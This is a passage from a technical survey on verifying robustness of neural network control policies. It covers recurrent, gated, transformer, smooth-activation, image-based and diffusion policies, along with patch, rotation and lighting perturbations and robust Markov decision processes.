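The most direct method is to unroll the RNN, as a verifier can do with a closed loop. Unrolled over 500 steps, a policy with 32 memory units becomes a feedforward network of 16,000 neurons. Akintunde and colleagues used unrolling in 2019 to verify agents together with their environments. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Marzari and Marchesini point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

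Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies by inferring an invariant, a condition on the memory that works by the same one-step induction as a barrier certificate. For the corridor robot, a suitable invariant is

0 ≤ m ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ d − m ≤ 0.

Each update leaves d − m unchanged, so checking the invariant takes only one copy of the network, and the invariant implies that d always stays between −1 and 1. Finding such an invariant is the hard part. Separate ranges for m and d would never work here, because the invariant has to relate the two. Jacoby and colleagues report that their prototype was orders of magnitude better than earlier tools. But precise invariants for nonlinear networks are hard to find, as Marzari and Marchesini note, and a loose invariant may be too weak to prove anything.

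A third approach, which Carr and colleagues proposed in 2021, extracts a finite automaton from the policy. One way is to divide the space of memories into cells and record which cell follows which for every observation. With ten intervals per unit, 8 units give 10⁸ cells and 32 units give 10³². Two memories in the same cell can lead to different cells, so the automaton may only approximate the network. A proof about the automaton applies to the network only if someone proves that the two choose the same actions. Otherwise, the operator has to run the automaton instead of the network.

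*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents the newest of the four methods, which computes exact reachable sets and represents them as hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map. A hybrid zonotope also has binary variables, and with k of them a single formula can describe up to 2ᵏ convex pieces. The method computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) of a starting state and the state it leads to, which preserves the relations between variables that a box discards. Fixing the starting states in this set gives the reachable states, and fixing the unsafe states gives the starting states that lead to them.

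A ReLU adds one binary variable at each step where it is unstable. In the largest example, a network with 4 memory units imitates two carts joined by springs, and a network with 8 units controls them. The sets needed 3 binary variables at the second time step and 9 at the fifth. If growth continued at that rate, an episode of 500 steps would need about 1,000. If the user caps this number, the method treats the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and relaxes the rest. The proof covers the network that imitates the carts, so applying it to real carts would also require a bound on the imitation error.

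| Method | Main cost | What it assumes | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | One copy of the network per step, exponential in the worst case | A fixed number of steps | 128 units over 45 steps, with linear bounds and a few splits |
| Invariants | Finding the invariant | A simple enough invariant exists | Prototype |
| Automaton extraction | Exponential in the number of memory units | The automaton acts like the network | Small networks |
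| Hybrid zonotopes | One binary variable per unstable ReLU and step | ReLU units, and a network that imitates the environment | 12 units over 5 steps |

As with closed loops, the problem is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit. Bollig proves this for a recurrent ReLU network that reads symbols from a finite list, where the problem is to decide whether some finite sequence brings the output to a given threshold. In the proof, the hidden state stores the probability that a randomized machine is in each of its states. It was already known to be undecidable whether some input makes such a machine accept with at least a given probability. The result is relevant to attacks on sensors because the inputs can vary freely, as they do when an adversary chooses each reading.

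### The products in gated networks

Practitioners usually prefer gated networks to plain RNNs, because they can learn to keep information for longer. One common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates each memory unit by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · gₜ.

Here gₜ is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and the gate zₜ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value it replaces. A second gate multiplies the old memory inside the formula for gₜ. The other common type, long short-term memory (LSTM), has a separate cell c:

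cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ and hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ),

where fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are gates. The network computes all gates from xₜ and hₜ₋₁.

Each of these products multiplies two uncertain numbers. Unlike a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, a product stays nonlinear however finely its input ranges are split. The tightest convex relaxation of a product can be wrong by up to a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. For a gate between 0 and 1 and a cell between −1 and 1, the error can reach 0.5. Halving both ranges reduces the maximum error to 0.125 but creates four cases.

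A box loosens the bounds further because the gate zₜ appears twice in the GRU formula. The new memory is a weighted average of hₜ₋₁ and gₜ, so it stays between −1 and 1. But if a verifier bounds the two products separately, it allows zₜ to be 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the limit on the memory rises to 2 after one step and 3 after two. The verifier can cap the bound at 1 for a GRU, but not for an LSTM, whose cell state can grow by almost 1 per step.

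*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) handles LSTMs by passing a polyhedron of possible hidden states from each step to the next, and certifies a speech recognizer on a recording of the word "stop". Lin and Hong tested LSTMs with up to 32 units and 7 steps. With 8 units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 failed certificates for two steps but 15 of 50 for seven. They attribute the drop to the four gate relaxations that each step adds.

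### RNN-ProVe and the memories a policy really has

RNN-ProVe, the method that Marzari and Marchesini introduce, estimates how often a policy misbehaves. It takes one state of the environment, with its observation, and considers all the memories that the agent could have on arriving there. The result is the share of those memories for which the policy chooses a harmful action. The method has four steps:

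1. Record pairs of environment state and hidden state while the policy trains.
2. Use these pairs to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state is feasible, meaning that the policy can have that memory in that state.
3. Draw hidden states at random from the whole range and discard those the classifier rejects.
4. Run the policy on the rest and count the harmful actions.

Marzari and Marchesini prove that measuring the exact volume of harmful memories is #P-hard. This holds even for a single step of an RNN. With the observation fixed, that step is a feedforward network whose input is the memory, so the hardness of counting for feedforward networks carries over.

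Like CROP, RNN-ProVe takes its sampling bound from Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the sampling error below ε with confidence 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

accepted hidden states. The same formula gives the number of test cases needed to measure the classifier's error rate. The total margin is the sum of the measured error rate and the two sampling errors. With a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time and 2% for each sampling error, the margin is 5%, and 99.9% overall confidence takes 10,368 samples of each kind. (The paper prints 10,362 and a slightly different formula, which would give 9,501.)

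Marzari and Marchesini tested GRU policies on two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles on about a fifth of the cells and sees only the neighbouring cells. Any action that leads to a collision is harmful. In the second, two agents have to push a box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. When an agent is in front of the box, any action other than pushing is harmful. The result for this task is the share for the worse agent.

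RNN-ProVe was compared with uniform sampling, which doesn't use the classifier, and with an earlier method based on linear bounds. For the comparison, the earlier method was adapted to compute volumes and given the same classifier. The margins in the table hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | GRU units | Linear bounds | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0% |
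| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | No result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61% |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | Not applicable | Not tested | 1.18% ± 1.76% |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | Not applicable | Not tested | 1.73% ± 2.12% |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case, although this can't include training the classifier. Uniform sampling gave far higher shares, which shows how much infeasible memories can distort a result. In the 4 × 4 grid, where feasibility could be tested exactly, the linear bounds gave 1.44% with the exact test, almost the same as with the learned one. The 8 × 8 policies had a share of 13% even though they had done well in training, so good training performance doesn't guarantee a low share. In the last three rows, the margin of error is larger than the estimate. The result for the 16 × 16 grid is compatible with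 any share of harmful memories from zero to 3.4%.

### What the estimate rests on

The classifier determines which memories count, so its mistakes matter more than the overall margin suggests. The theorem gives the error as a share of all hidden states, while the table gives shares of the accepted ones. In the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the candidates and was wrong on 1.64% of its test cases. If its error rate was the same on the candidates, as many as one in eight accepted memories could be infeasible.

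The word "volume" is also a problem. These tasks have finitely many observations, so an episode of limited length has finitely many histories, and only finitely many memories are truly feasible. A finite set of points has no volume, so RNN-ProVe must be measuring a region around those points, whose size depends on how the classifier generalizes. RNN-ProVe also gives every memory in that region equal weight, however rarely the policy would reach it.

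RNN-ProVe's most serious limitation for robustness is that its training data come from the policy's own undisturbed episodes. Suppose an adversary can shift each of the corridor robot's readings by 0.1. If the robot starts at 0.5 and later stands there again, the adversary can make the first reading 0.4 and the latest one 0.6. The robot then remembers m = 0.6 and d = 0.2, although its position and starting point are both 0.5. In the training data, m always equals the true position, so a perfect classifier would reject this memory. RNN-ProVe would therefore leave out the cases the attack creates. Adding attacked episodes to the training data would help, but only against attacks similar to those in the data.

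Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification takes too much computation and is a poor fit for policies with memory, because it ignores how often violations occur. Their argument is reasonable when the disturbances are random. But an adversary can steer the policy towards the rare memories that cause harm, so their share of the total is a poor measure of the risk.

### Worst-case guarantees for long memories

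A worst-case certificate has to cover every memory that permitted false readings can create. Its invariant must cover the environment and the memory together, because whether a memory is harmful can depend on the position. For the corridor robot with sensor errors of up to 0.1, m is always within 0.1 of the true position, and d − m is always within 0.1 of minus the true starting point. The remembered distance d is therefore off by at most 0.2, whatever the adversary does and however long the episode lasts.

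For a trained GRU, nobody knows such a relation in advance, so a program has to search for it. With 32 memory units and the four state variables of CartPole, the search has 36 dimensions. The control certificates in VNN-COMP involved at most six state variables. As in reachability analysis, the verifier also needs a model of the environment.

Memories that fade are easier to certify. Suppose each update shrinks any difference between two memories by a factor ρ below 1, and a change in a reading changes the memory by at most L times as much. If an adversary changes every reading by up to ε, the memory is never off by more than

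Lε / (1 − ρ).

If a single-decision certificate covers that much error in the memory at every step of a deterministic episode with a fixed start, the adversary can't change any action. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit on this error is 0.1 for ρ = 0.9 and 1 for ρ = 0.99. But with ρ = 0.9, at most 0.5% of a reading's effect is left after 50 steps, compared with up to 61% for ρ = 0.99. Reducing L also lowers the limit, but then a signpost that the robot passes only once would barely affect its memory. Fading is not strictly necessary, since the corridor robot never forgets its starting point and its error still stays within 0.2. Its error stays that small because the errors in the intermediate readings cancel exactly, which training alone is unlikely to produce.

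## Attention, smooth activations, image inputs and generative action heads

A transformer policy needs no recurrent memory because it takes a window of past observations as input at every step. Recent robot policies often combine a transformer with smooth activation functions, camera images and a generative action head, which produces each action from random noise. Each of these components loosens the bounds or leaves a verifier for ReLU networks with no usable property to prove.

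### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that stand for words, image patches or observations. In an attention head, every token produces a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. The head compares one token's query q with each key kⱼ to get a score,

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

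aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ),

and the head outputs the average of the values under these weights.

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights. Attention, like a gated recurrent network, multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, both in the scores and in the final average. Suppose that one entry x of the query and one entry y of the key each lie between −1 and 1, so that xy does too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presented the first verifier for this architecture, bound such a product from above with a plane, here

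xy ≤ x − y + 1.

At x = 1, y = −1, the plane gives 3, although the product is −1. Another valid plane, y − x + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 at x = −1, y = 1. The minimum of the two planes is a much tighter bound, but it isn't linear, and keeping both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use a ReLU to combine the two planes. In the example, the smaller one equals

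(x − y + 1) − ReLU(2x − 2y).

A verifier can replace this ReLU with the linear function α(2x − 2y), and the result is a valid upper bound for every α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 recovers the two planes, while α = 1/2 gives the constant 1, the tightest constant bound over the whole square. An optimizer can search for the best α, as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

As in gated networks, even the tightest relaxation of a product can be off by 0.25 when both ranges have width 1. An attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds 64 products and divides the sum by 8, so its attention score could be off by 2. An error of 2 in one score changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

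### Why a varying query makes attention hard to certify

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the products of queries and keys make attention hard to certify, not the softmax. If the scores vary independently within known ranges and the values are fixed, sorting the tokens by value is enough to find the exact worst case. But deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard even with only two tokens that vary in boxes, one of which supplies the query. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

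Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an approximation within 1/200 of the output's range when the score between the two tokens can vary over an interval of length 1.12 to 2.

If the query is fixed, however, the exact worst case takes only polynomial time for common perturbation sets. Suppose a head reads two tokens. One has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The other has a score of u and a value of 2 − u, where the adversary chooses u between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds weight and value separately combines the largest weight, 0.73 at u = 1, with the largest value, 3 at u = −1, and gets 2.19. An exact method asks whether the output can exceed some number λ. Multiplying by the softmax denominator turns this into

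eᵘ(2 − u − λ) − λ > 0.

For λ = 1, the left side is eᵘ(1 − u) − 1, which never rises above 0 and equals 0 at u = 0. The true maximum is therefore 1. Each additional token adds one term, which the verifier can maximize separately. If the query varied, it would appear in every term, and the verifier could no longer maximize them separately.

The exact method also works for any query when each token comes from a short list, such as a word and its synonyms, because the verifier can try every candidate for the query. This could help with a robot's written instructions. It helps less with sensor attacks, because the query often comes from the current observation, which the adversary can change.

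*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the broader question of whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one input, of any length. No algorithm can answer this for every encoder, even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only logarithmically with the input length. With fixed-width arithmetic, the problem is in NEXP for encoders with periodic positional encodings. A policy reads a window of limited length with fixed precision, so this undecidability result doesn't apply to it.

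### What transformer verifiers have certified

Shi and colleagues tested transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, using models with one to three layers and four attention heads per layer. They computed how far the vector for one word could move without changing the classification. The table shows average l2 radii for ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word that changes the classification, which is an upper bound on the true radius.

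| Layers | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The certified radius drops from 48% of the upper limit to 7% over three layers. On a set of film reviews it drops from 69% to 29%, so the drop also depends on the training data. Shi and colleagues also made the task easier by removing the variance from layer normalization, the step that rescales each token. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT because these were too hard to verify tightly.

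Their method saves time by carrying bounds forward through each attention layer as functions of the perturbed words only. On smaller networks, this cut the computation from about 140 seconds to 26 with almost no loss of precision. The saving depends on few words being perturbed, but an attacker with access to a policy's sensor may have changed every observation in the policy's window.

Later verifiers have tightened individual bounds more than they have increased the size of the networks that can be verified. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) certified 2,628 of 4,500 cases for small attention networks that classify handwritten digits, and left tight bounds on products to future work. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They report clearly tighter bounds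 on most tasks, but longer running times.

Ataei measured the looseness on each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately, perturbing each of five tokens by up to 1% of its length. CROWN's bound typically overshot the worst output found by 2.17 times the output's actual range. A semidefinite relaxation that couples scores and values overshot by 0.098 times that range. It took a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with about 0.02 seconds for CROWN. With 13 tokens, the relaxation took 382 seconds.

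These are single heads, and the errors grow when a verifier passes bounds through a whole block. One source of error is layer normalization, which computes the variance of a token's 768 entries, and this involves the sum of their squares. If the entries can move by a total l2 distance of ρ, the squares of their movements sum to at most ρ². A verifier that treats the entries separately lets each of them move by the full ρ, and Ataei finds that this overstates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767. For the second-order effects of entire GPT-2 blocks, the median predicted overestimate was a factor of 140, and CROWN's actual bounds were even looser.

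### Decision Transformers and robot policies that read instructions

A Decision Transformer predicts the next action from recent observations, recent actions and the total reward it should aim for. A vision-language-action policy converts camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. As of October 2026, neither kind of policy appears to have a published robustness certificate.

Existing work on Decision Transformers relies on training and testing. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) train the policy to aim for the reward it would get against the worst opponent, instead of the reward it happened to get in the data. This policy earned more against strong test opponents than other Decision Transformers did. But a stronger opponent might lower that reward, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence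 Modeling* (2025) argues that the method falls short in games with random outcomes. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Decision Transformers in a method with provable safety, which is different from robustness to false observations.

A certificate for a Decision Transformer would have to cover far more than one changed word. With a window of 20 steps, an adversary may have altered 20 observations, which may in turn have changed the 20 actions in the window. The requested reward is also an input, so a certificate for one target does not cover a higher one. Vision-language-action policies are also harder to certify because of their size. They often have billions of parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million.

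Policy smoothing could in principle certify both kinds of policy, since it needs only their outputs. But if computing one action takes 0.1 seconds, 10,000 episodes of 500 steps take almost six days on one machine.

### Activations that never become linear

Splitting an unstable ReLU produces two linear pieces, but tanh, sigmoid (1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)) and GELU (zΦ(z)) stay curved however finely a verifier splits them. Over a range of width w, the straight line between the ends of the tanh curve can be off by almost 0.1w². Halving the range divides this error by four but never removes it. Branch and bound can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may split forever if the worst case exactly equals the threshold.

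Exact arithmetic doesn't settle such cases either. tanh(1) is not the root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, and comparing expressions built from such numbers can be very difficult.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) ask whether any algorithm can decide these questions. A property of a sigmoid network can be written as a statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and exponentials. Algorithms can decide all such statements that have no exponentials. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for those with exponentials, but one does if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This is an unproven conjecture in number theory that, roughly, exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. Verification of sigmoid networks with rational weights is therefore decidable if the conjecture is true. If it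 is false, the question remains open.

For a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. The trick is to replace an input x with Y = eˣ. The sigmoid of 2x then becomes

Y² / (Y² + 1),

which contains no exponential, and limits on x become limits on Y. A second layer would need the exponential of this fraction, so the trick works only once.

The theorem also requires e to the power of each hidden bias to be a fraction, and sets a similar condition on the input limits. The bias condition rules out a stored bias of 0.7, for example, because e to the power of any nonzero fraction is irrational. A bias of ln 2, about 0.693, would meet the condition, but a computer can store that number only approximately.

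A tolerance avoids the dependence on Schanuel's conjecture. Ivanov and colleagues note that the problem becomes decidable if every constraint may be off by some small δ. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study a version in which the verifier must answer "unsafe" if some input brings the output within δ of the unsafe region, and "safe" if no input brings it within 2δ. Either answer is acceptable in between. They show that this problem is NP-complete for networks six neurons wide with tanh, sigmoid, GELU or almost any other common activation. It remains NP-complete for a closed loop if the number of steps is written in unary. Smooth networks are thus about as hard to verify as ReLU networks in the worst case if the designer accepts a small margin of error, which is a modest concession because computers only approximate tanh anyway.

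Smoothness can even be useful. For a fixed z, let g(t) be the sigmoid of tz. It starts at 1/2 when t = 0, ends at the sigmoid of z when t = 1, and satisfies the differential equation

g′ = z · g · (1 − g).

Verisig rewrites the network as such equations so that an existing tool for physical systems can analyse the network and its environment together. Ivanov and colleagues used it to prove that a policy for the Mountain Car task gets an underpowered car up a hill, and that a network-controlled quadrotor reaches its goal without colliding. The running time for the network grew linearly with the number of layers. A mixed-integer encoding was faster on small networks but took exponentially longer on deeper ones.

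### Why pixels make neurons unstable

Atari agents usually receive four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If an adversary can change each of them by ε, the weighted sum z in a first-layer neuron can move in either direction by

ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|.

To keep z at a similar size for any number of inputs n, designers commonly start training with random weights of about 1/√n. The sum of their absolute values is then about 0.8√n, which grows with n even though z does not. The table shows the effect of one brightness level, ε = 1/255, if z is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. These figures are rough because trained weights will differ.

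| Inputs to the neuron | Possible change in z | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in CartPole | 0.006 | 0.5% |
| 256, an 8 by 8 patch of four frames | 0.05 | 4% |
| 28,224, four whole frames | 0.53 | 40% |

Most image encoders begin with convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch. This keeps the first ranges narrow, but later layers widen them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the growth rate for interval bounds as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute weights. For layers of 512 neurons with random weights of the kind just described, the bounds widen by a factor of about 18 per layer, while the real signals stay about the same size.

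Measured radii also depend strongly on the norm. In Shi and colleagues' one-layer review classifier, the average certified radius for one word was 0.483 in the l2 norm and 0.043 in the l∞ norm. CROP's Freeway certificate has an l2 radius of 1.2 per frame, which does not quite cover changing every colour value by one brightness level.

A transformer image encoder has both problems. Cutting an 84 by 84 frame into 12 by 12 patches gives 49 tokens, all of them uncertain. For heads of the size used in GPT-2, the matrix in Ataei's semidefinite relaxation would grow from about 2,500 rows for 13 tokens to about 9,500 for 49.

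### Actions without a second-best choice

A certificate for a discrete action relies on the margin between the best and second-best actions. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, has no second-best value, and almost any change in the observation will alter it slightly. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) presents a method for training agents to achieve larger certified rewards under policy smoothing. The method uses the two highest Q-values and is limited to discrete actions.

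Bound propagation can still prove that a continuous action changes by at most η. Whether that matters depends on the environment. Suppose that an action error of η moves the next state by at most η, and that each step of the closed loop multiplies existing deviations by at most ρ. After t steps, the state is off by no more than

η · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹).

With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1 for ρ = 0.9, 1 for ρ = 1, and 1,378 for ρ = 1.1. An action certificate that is useful for a stable system can therefore be useless for an unstable one. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of deviation, multiplying the limit by K bounds the loss at each step. A penalty for crashing has no such K, because an arbitrarily small deviation can determine whether the robot hits the wall. The designer then has to prove that the robot keeps a safe distance.

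Policies that choose actions randomly are no easier to certify. Many draw a continuous action from a normal distribution centered on the network's output, with standard deviation σ. At γ = 0.99, the reward bound of Zhang and colleagues described earlier is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.005 in total variation. For a single action coordinate, this means the network's output can move by at most 1.25% of σ.

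Reachability analysis (used in the Mountain Car proof) and policy smoothing do not need a bound on how much each action changes, so they avoid these conversions.

### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts with a random action and applies the same network to it many times, often between ten and a hundred. Each application uses the observation to remove some of the noise. A verifier can unroll this process, as it does for a closed loop, but the unrolled network is large even for a single decision. Unrolling 100 applications of a network with three layers of 256 neurons produces a network with 76,800 neurons.

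Bounds also loosen with each application of the network, as they do with each step of a closed loop. Suppose the starting action lies between −1 and 1, and the network's correction is always minus half the current action. After ten applications, the true range of actions has a width of 0.002, but bounding the action and the correction separately gives a width of 115. Linear bounds avoid this error but not the relaxation error of unstable neurons.

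The starting noise usually comes from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a certificate must either fix the noise or bound the probability of a bad action. A small change in the observation can also switch the policy between two good actions, such as steering a robot left or right around an obstacle. A certificate that requires the action to stay the same would then fail, although both routes are safe. Averaging the two actions, as CROP averages Q-values, could steer the robot into the obstacle. A useful certificate would have to show that every action the policy can generate leads to a safe outcome.

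No such certificate for a diffusion policy seems to have appeared by October 2026. Vision-language-action policies with a diffusion head would need one that also covers attention, smooth activations and camera images.

| Component | Main obstacle | Largest certified case known | Missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Products of uncertain queries and keys | Text classifiers up to TinyBERT | Tight bounds through many layers with every token perturbed |
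| Decision Transformers and vision-language-action policies | Many perturbed tokens, very large networks | None | A certificate for one decision of a full-size policy |
| Smooth activations | No split makes them linear | Mountain Car and a simulated quadrotor | Exact decidability for deep networks without Schanuel's conjecture |
| Image inputs | Small changes to many pixels add up | Freeway over 200 steps, l2 radius 1.2 per frame | A useful l∞ certificate for a full game |
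| Continuous actions | No margin between actions | Aurora, with nine inputs each varying over 70% of its range | A general link from action changes to reward in tasks with crashes |
| Diffusion heads | Repeated network calls, random starts, several good actions | None | A proof that covers all generated actions |

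## Perturbations beyond small changes to observations

Most of the certificates so far use a norm ball, the set of all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. Norm balls keep proofs short because the maximum of a linear function over one has a simple formula, which bound propagation relies on, and because Gaussian noise, like an l2 ball, is symmetric in all directions. The ball is also the same in every state and at every step, so the proof doesn't depend on what caused the disturbance.

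Many real disturbances are large. A sticker on a camera lens changes some pixels completely, and a tilted camera changes most of the image. A worn brake, a falsified training log or an unfamiliar driver in the next lane can do harm even if every sensor reading is correct.

### Patches on the image

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within an l∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image. A policy with a certified l∞ radius of 0.5 at every observation would therefore have to choose the same action for every image. A sticker can change a pixel by 1, so no policy whose actions depend on its camera images can have norm certificates large enough to cover stickers at every observation.

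The l2 norm has a similar problem. A white sticker of 8 by 8 pixels changes a black frame by an l2 distance of 8. But if the ball in Pong covers four white pixels on a black background, moving it changes eight pixels by 1, an l2 distance of only about 2.8. If the agent should act differently before and after the move, the certified radii of the two frames can't both exceed about 1.4, because the image halfway between them would then need two different actions.

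A patch certificate covers every position and every content of a sticker. An 8 by 8 sticker has 77² = 5,929 possible positions in an 84 by 84 frame. At each position, the 64 covered pixels can take any value and the rest stay fixed, so the perturbation set is a box and bound propagation works as usual. Each position needs its own proof, so certifying one decision takes 5,929 proofs, and certifying a 500-step episode takes about 3 million. Because the box is so wide in the covered pixels, most first-layer neurons whose inputs all lie under the sticker will be unstable.

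Levine and Feizi published a defence for image classifiers in 2020 that needs less computation. Applied to a policy, it would run the network separately on many narrow strips of the frame, count each output as a vote, and take the action with the most votes. With 84 overlapping strips, each four columns wide, an 8-column sticker touches at most 11 strips. If the winning action leads by more than 22 votes, no sticker of that size can change it. However, a four-column strip of a Pong frame rarely shows both the ball and the agent's paddle, so most votes would be based on too little information.

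Both methods assume one sticker of known size. If the sticker is on an object in the scene, its apparent size changes as the agent moves, so the certificate has to cover all those sizes.

### Rotations and lighting

Some image changes are large but depend on only a few numbers. In CARRL's Pong experiment, the attacker could only move the ball, so there were eight possible images to consider instead of an enormous norm ball. Similarly, when a camera tilts, the angle θ alone determines the disturbed image.

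Even a small rotation changes some pixels a lot. In an 84 by 84 frame, rotating the image by 2 degrees moves points at the edge by about 1.5 pixels. A thin white line on a black background can move off its old pixels entirely, and those pixels change from 1 (white) to 0 (black).

To certify every rotation angle between −2 and 2 degrees, a verifier can divide the range into 400 pieces of 0.01 degrees. If the rotated image is interpolated from neighbouring pixels, every pixel value stays within about 0.007, or about two brightness levels, of its value at the middle of the piece, so each piece fits in an l∞ ball of that radius. A verifier needs fewer pieces if it bounds each pixel value by linear functions of the angle θ, because these bounds capture how the pixel values change together. But the number of pieces multiplies with each added parameter, so 400 pieces each for rotation, sideways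 shift and zoom would give 64 million combinations.

Changes in brightness and contrast are easier to certify, because they turn each pixel value s into a·s + b, with the same a and b for the whole image. The verifier can add this formula to the network as an extra layer with two inputs. If the brightness shifts by b, the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron changes by b·Σwᵢ, and the positive and negative weights largely cancel. An l∞ ball that contains the shift allows a change of b·Σ|wᵢ|. For a neuron with random weights that sees four whole Atari frames, and a shift of 0.1, the typical change is about 0.1, while the ball allows 13. (Pixels that reach pure black or white add some unstable neurons, because their values stop changing there.)

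Randomized smoothing can use the same structure by adding noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Suppose a camera mount bends by up to 2 degrees before the episode and stays bent. The agent can rotate every frame by one random angle, drawn once per episode. The adversary's budget is then 2 degrees, however long the episode lasts. With a noise level of σ = 10 degrees and a success rate of 95% without the bend, the policy smoothing formula guarantees a success rate of at least 93%. If the adversary could choose a new tilt at each of 500 steps, and the agent drew new noise each time, the guarantee would fall to 0.2%. Both figures assume that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the total angle. Interpolation makes this slightly wrong, so a complete proof must also bound the difference.

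All these methods need a formula that computes the disturbed image from the clean one. When a camera actually moves, it also captures things the clean image doesn't contain, and glare and rain have no short formula. A designer could instead train a second network to generate disturbed images from a few numbers, but the certificate would then cover only the images this network can produce.

### Uncertain rules of the environment

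A robust Markov decision process replaces the transition rule with a set of possible rules, called the uncertainty set. The value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst rule in the set. Computing this value, known as policy evaluation, therefore certifies the policy's expected reward against changed dynamics. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that policy evaluation is NP-hard without assumptions on the uncertainty set.

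The usual assumption is sa-rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty for each state-action pair is independent of the others. If the uncertainty set contains one transition rule that makes the brakes weak on wet roads and another that makes the steering slow on dry roads, it must also contain a rule that does both.

A machine with two states shows why this helps. It earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. At each step, a working machine breaks with probability p, between 0.1 and 0.3, and a mechanic repairs a broken one with probability q, between 0.5 and 0.9. The policy is fixed and γ is 0.9. If p and q are independent, the values W (working) and B (broken) satisfy

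W = 1 + 0.9 · min over p of [(1 − p)W + pB]

B = 0.9 · min over q of [qW + (1 − q)B].

A working machine is worth more than a broken one, so the worst p is 0.3 and the worst q is 0.5. Each minimum involves only one state, and iterating the two equations converges to W = 6.7.

Now suppose that both probabilities depend on the temperature x, which has an unknown but constant value between 0 and 1:

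p = 0.1 + 0.2x and q = 0.5 + 0.4x.

Heat makes the machine break more often, but it also speeds up repairs because the sealant dries faster. The worst p requires x = 1 and the worst q requires x = 0, so the two can't occur together. The true worst case is x = 1, where W is 7.7. The independent model's lower bound of 6.7 is valid but too pessimistic.

A program can try many values of one shared temperature, but this approach may not be feasible with many states and shared quantities. If each of 100 states has two possible rules, an independent model takes 200 comparisons per pass, but a coupled model can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of rules.

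### The hardness of coupled uncertainty

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing a policy's worst-case value under coupled uncertainty is hard in general. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates their theorem that deciding whether this value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard for non-rectangular sets described by linear constraints. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the value to within ε in time polynomial in the problem size and log(1/ε).

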